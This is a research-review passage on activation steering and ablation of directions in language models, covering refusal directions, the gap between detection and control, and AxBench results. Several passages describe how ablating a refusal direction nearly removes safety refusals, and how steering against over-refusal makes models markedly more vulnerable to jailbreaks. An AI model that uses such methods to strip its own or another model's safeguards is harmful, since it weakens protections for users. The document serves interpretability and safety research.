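Steering tests whether a push along a direction is sufficient to produce a behavior, and ablation tests whether the component along it is necessary. The two tests respond differently to a direction that is only roughly right. Suppose a behavior depends on the activation's component along a unit vector u, and the researcher's direction is a unit vector r whose cosine with u is c. A push of length L along r moves the activation by Lc along u, so a longer push makes up for a small c. Ablation has no such adjustment. If an activation's relevant part lies along u, removing its component along r reduces that part by only a fraction c².

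| Cosine with the direction the model uses | Push needed to move 1 unit along it | Movement in other directions | Share that ablation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 1% |

Joad and colleagues saw this difference with 11 refusal directions, which typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Steering with any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with nearly the same trade-off. A direction built from questions too incomplete to answer worked much like one built from hate speech, although the directions from non-safety categories took effect slightly more gradually. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing context.

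Ablation did distinguish the categories. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories, such as ambiguous requests or ones beyond its abilities. A researcher who had only tested steering could have concluded that any one of the 11 directions was the refusal direction.

The wording of the examples can also change a vector a lot without changing its average effect. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same dataset ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. Successful steering therefore can't show that a vector is the only or best one for a behavior.

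A confound in the examples lowers c and can produce a direction that detects and steers a behavior but does not reduce it when ablated. In an experiment on Gemma 2 posted on a forum in 2026, a difference-of-means direction detected and steered refusals, but ablating it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Removing the main direction along which examples with the same label varied, then recomputing the difference of means, gave a new direction. Ablating the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. In Llama 3, a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy passed all three tests, while a logistic-regression direction detected and steered sycophancy but had no clear effect when ablated.

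The author proposed choosing between the two versions of the difference of means by the cosine between them, with a threshold of 0.80. This rule was right in all 22 cases, but the author had set the threshold on those same cases, so the result is weak evidence that the rule works on new ones.

If ablating a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use that direction. The same information may exist elsewhere in the activations, and later components can use that copy or rebuild what the ablation removed. If two directions carry the same signal and either is enough to produce the behavior, ablating just one won't change the behavior, but ablating both will.

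A successful ablation can also mislead, because it sets the score along the direction to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. If harmless prompts average 5 and harmful ones average 8, zero is abnormal for both, and the abnormal value itself may cause the change in behavior. Setting the score to the harmless average of 5 would be a better test, because it leaves typical harmless prompts almost unchanged.

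### Large pushes and tuned strengths

Researchers can usually find some strength at which adding a vector changes the output, so the strength they use matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task and add to a model's activations to make it perform that task. The added vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalized scale, while the effects of four other directions of equal length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, and three of the comparison directions had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665.

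A random direction reached only 0.175 in Qwen, so comparing the vector only with random directions would have made it look specific. SteerCheck's sign-flipped directions revealed a similar problem. The study also kept the task fixed and changed which labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. So even in Llama, the vector may have promoted particular outputs instead of the task.

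Strong steering also damages the text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception and imitations of famous people. As they increased the strength, the target trait usually became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting, a difference that scoring only the trait would have missed.

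Choosing the steering strength by its test score inflates the result, as does choosing the layer that way. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *AXBENCH*. They gave the model ten instructions for each concept, used five to choose among 14 strengths, and reported scores on the other five.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The researchers built each vector from 40% of a dataset, chose the layer on 10% and tested on the remaining half. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as the steering strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, raising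 the strength lowered that preference on almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters when they built the vectors, but balancing can't make the model respond equally to steering toward A and toward B. Steering worked better on the corrigibility questions when B was the corrigible answer, and on a self-awareness dataset when A was the target answer.

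They also changed the system prompt or the user's message to encourage or discourage the behavior. Vectors that worked with one prompt mostly worked with another, though usually less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a practical limitation, because people most want to steer a model toward behavior it would not otherwise show.

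Braun and colleagues found similar results on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A useless vector would move about half of them the wrong way. If the effects in a dataset followed a bell curve and a third of them were negative, the average effect would be only 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 independent test questions, that average would still be more than nine standard errors above zero, so a paper could report a highly significant effect for a vector that backfires on a third of the questions.

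These models are now old, and newer ones may respond more consistently. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues) retested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results varied substantially between models. The original studies had used only a handful of models. Most of this research also relies on multiple-choice questions or toy tasks, as *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) points out, and a shift in preference between two answer letters may not carry over to free text. Arditi and colleagues note that an earlier refusal vector, which Panickssery and colleagues built from multiple-choice pairs, changed the chosen answers but not longer replies.

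### Does separation predict steering?

Separation can help predict whether steering will work, even though it is poor evidence for what a direction represents. Braun and colleagues measured how closely each pair's difference lined up with the steering vector. Datasets with closer agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite effect. Greater separation along the vector, measured by d′, predicted similar results.

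Both measurements use the same examples that were used to build the vector, so the self-term contributes to them. For pure noise, the average cosine between one pair's difference and the mean of N differences is about 1/√N, or 0.06 with 250 pairs. That is too small to create strong agreement, and it adds about the same amount to every dataset. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* interprets weak agreement as a sign that no single direction approximates the behavior well.

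Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of 0.76 between separation and the steering effect, so separation accounts for about 58% of the variance in that effect. The correlation was 0.74 when they controlled for differences between datasets, and the same when they instead controlled for differences between layers. Within single models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. They caution that an unknown third factor could produce both the separation and the steering effect.

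Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviors, separation and steering had a correlation of −0.045, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.24. Sampling error can't explain the difference from the other study's 0.76, but the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as a gap between activations and in another as a gap between the examples' trait scores. They didn't divide either gap by the spread of the examples. They also measured how strongly the steered replies showed a trait, not how much steering had changed it, so a trait the model already shows without steering would score well.

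They also found that the raw gap shrank as they added examples, while steering improved. This surprised them, but the self-term predicts it. In the earlier example with a real shift of length 2 and noise in 4,096 dimensions, increasing the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000 reduces the average gap |v|² from about 45 to about 8 and raises the cosine between the computed direction and the true one from 0.30 to 0.70. A large raw gap from a small dataset may therefore indicate a worse vector. Researchers should compare separation only between datasets of similar size, and measure it relative to the spread.

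### Directions that detect but do not steer

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. In the detection test, each method must recognize text that contains the concept. In the steering test, a language model gives each reply three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

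| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The first three methods detect concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. The gap between detection and steering is even clearer in the rows for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into thousands of separate features. Choosing the feature that best detected a concept, instead of the one whose description matched the concept, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

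This is partly because detection was easy. A classifier using only word counts reached 0.914, so a direction could do well by responding to a few typical words. The steering scores are also strict. A reply that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets zero, so the probe's direction could have affected the text even though it scored 0.098.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly in leave-one-out tests from layer 5 onward. But adding the difference-of-means direction made the model refuse less and invent more answers. Removing a different detection direction from the final activation for the Norlandia question barely changed the model's next-token prediction.

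The researchers concluded that the model knows when something is fake but does not act on that knowledge. A simpler reading is that the probe detects unfamiliar names, since the length of the name's input vector alone identified the fakes with 83% accuracy, before any processing by the model. The probe also separated obscure real things from famous ones, which fits both readings. Although it detected fakes perfectly on held-out questions, its direction could not control the model's behavior.

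Galeone and colleagues also built two directions from the model's output weights, which turn activations into words. The first contrasted cautious openings with confident ones and served as a detector. The second contrasted refusal words with compliance words. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.12 in this model and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They present this as a stable signature of the gap between detection and control.

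The word lists may explain that number. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", while "It" counts toward one direction and against the other. If the words' vectors were all of equal length and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. It would also give about the same value in every model, before and after training to follow instructions. Building the two directions from lists that share no words would show whether any alignment remains.

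In the study's positive case, the model chose between plain JSON and JSON wrapped in code formatting. One direction, also taken from the output weights, detected the format and changed it on every query, while none of 100 random directions did. However, a direction built from activations for the two formats was nearly perpendicular to it. As the team acknowledges, a low cosine between a detecting direction and a controlling one therefore does not show that a behavior is hard to steer.

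Steering with the detecting direction rotated 15 degrees toward the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on 30 new questions about subtly invented facts, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. Such a small angle could matter because, by the earlier formula, about 26% of the push goes toward refusal, which is enough when the push is strong. The team did not report results for the original detecting direction on these questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rotation.

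### Effects on related behavior

A direction can pass both intervention tests and still control something broader than its name suggests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide specificity into three requirements: steering should preserve general abilities, preserve closely related behavior, and still preserve that behavior when the prompts change. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, one fully tested the second requirement, another partly tested it, and none tested the third.

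They steered four models to reduce over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behavior to preserve was refusing harmful requests, and they included examples of this when building the directions. The table gives their results for the difference of means, before and after steering.

| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak |
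|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

On ordinary harmful requests, the steering looks fairly precise, and scores for general knowledge and mathematics did not fall significantly. When jailbreak text preceded the same requests, safety fell by 15 to 28 points. Four other ways of building the direction also made all four models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on the supplied text over their own memory. The models used relevant text more faithfully, but irrelevant text misled them more often.

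Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activation toward those of harmless requests, so a push meant for harmless requests also affects it. A plot of two principal components for one model supports this, though it omits most of the activation.

Part of the drop could also come from how often the models replied safely to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 97% of plain harmful requests, so most of those requests were probably far from the point where it would comply, while the jailbroken requests were close to it. If the model's tendency to reply safely follows a bell curve, a uniform shift that lowers 97% to 93% would also lower 55% to about 39%, which would account for a little over half of the drop to 27%. This can't explain Gemma's results, because its replies to plain harmful requests became slightly safer while its resistance to jailbreaks fell.
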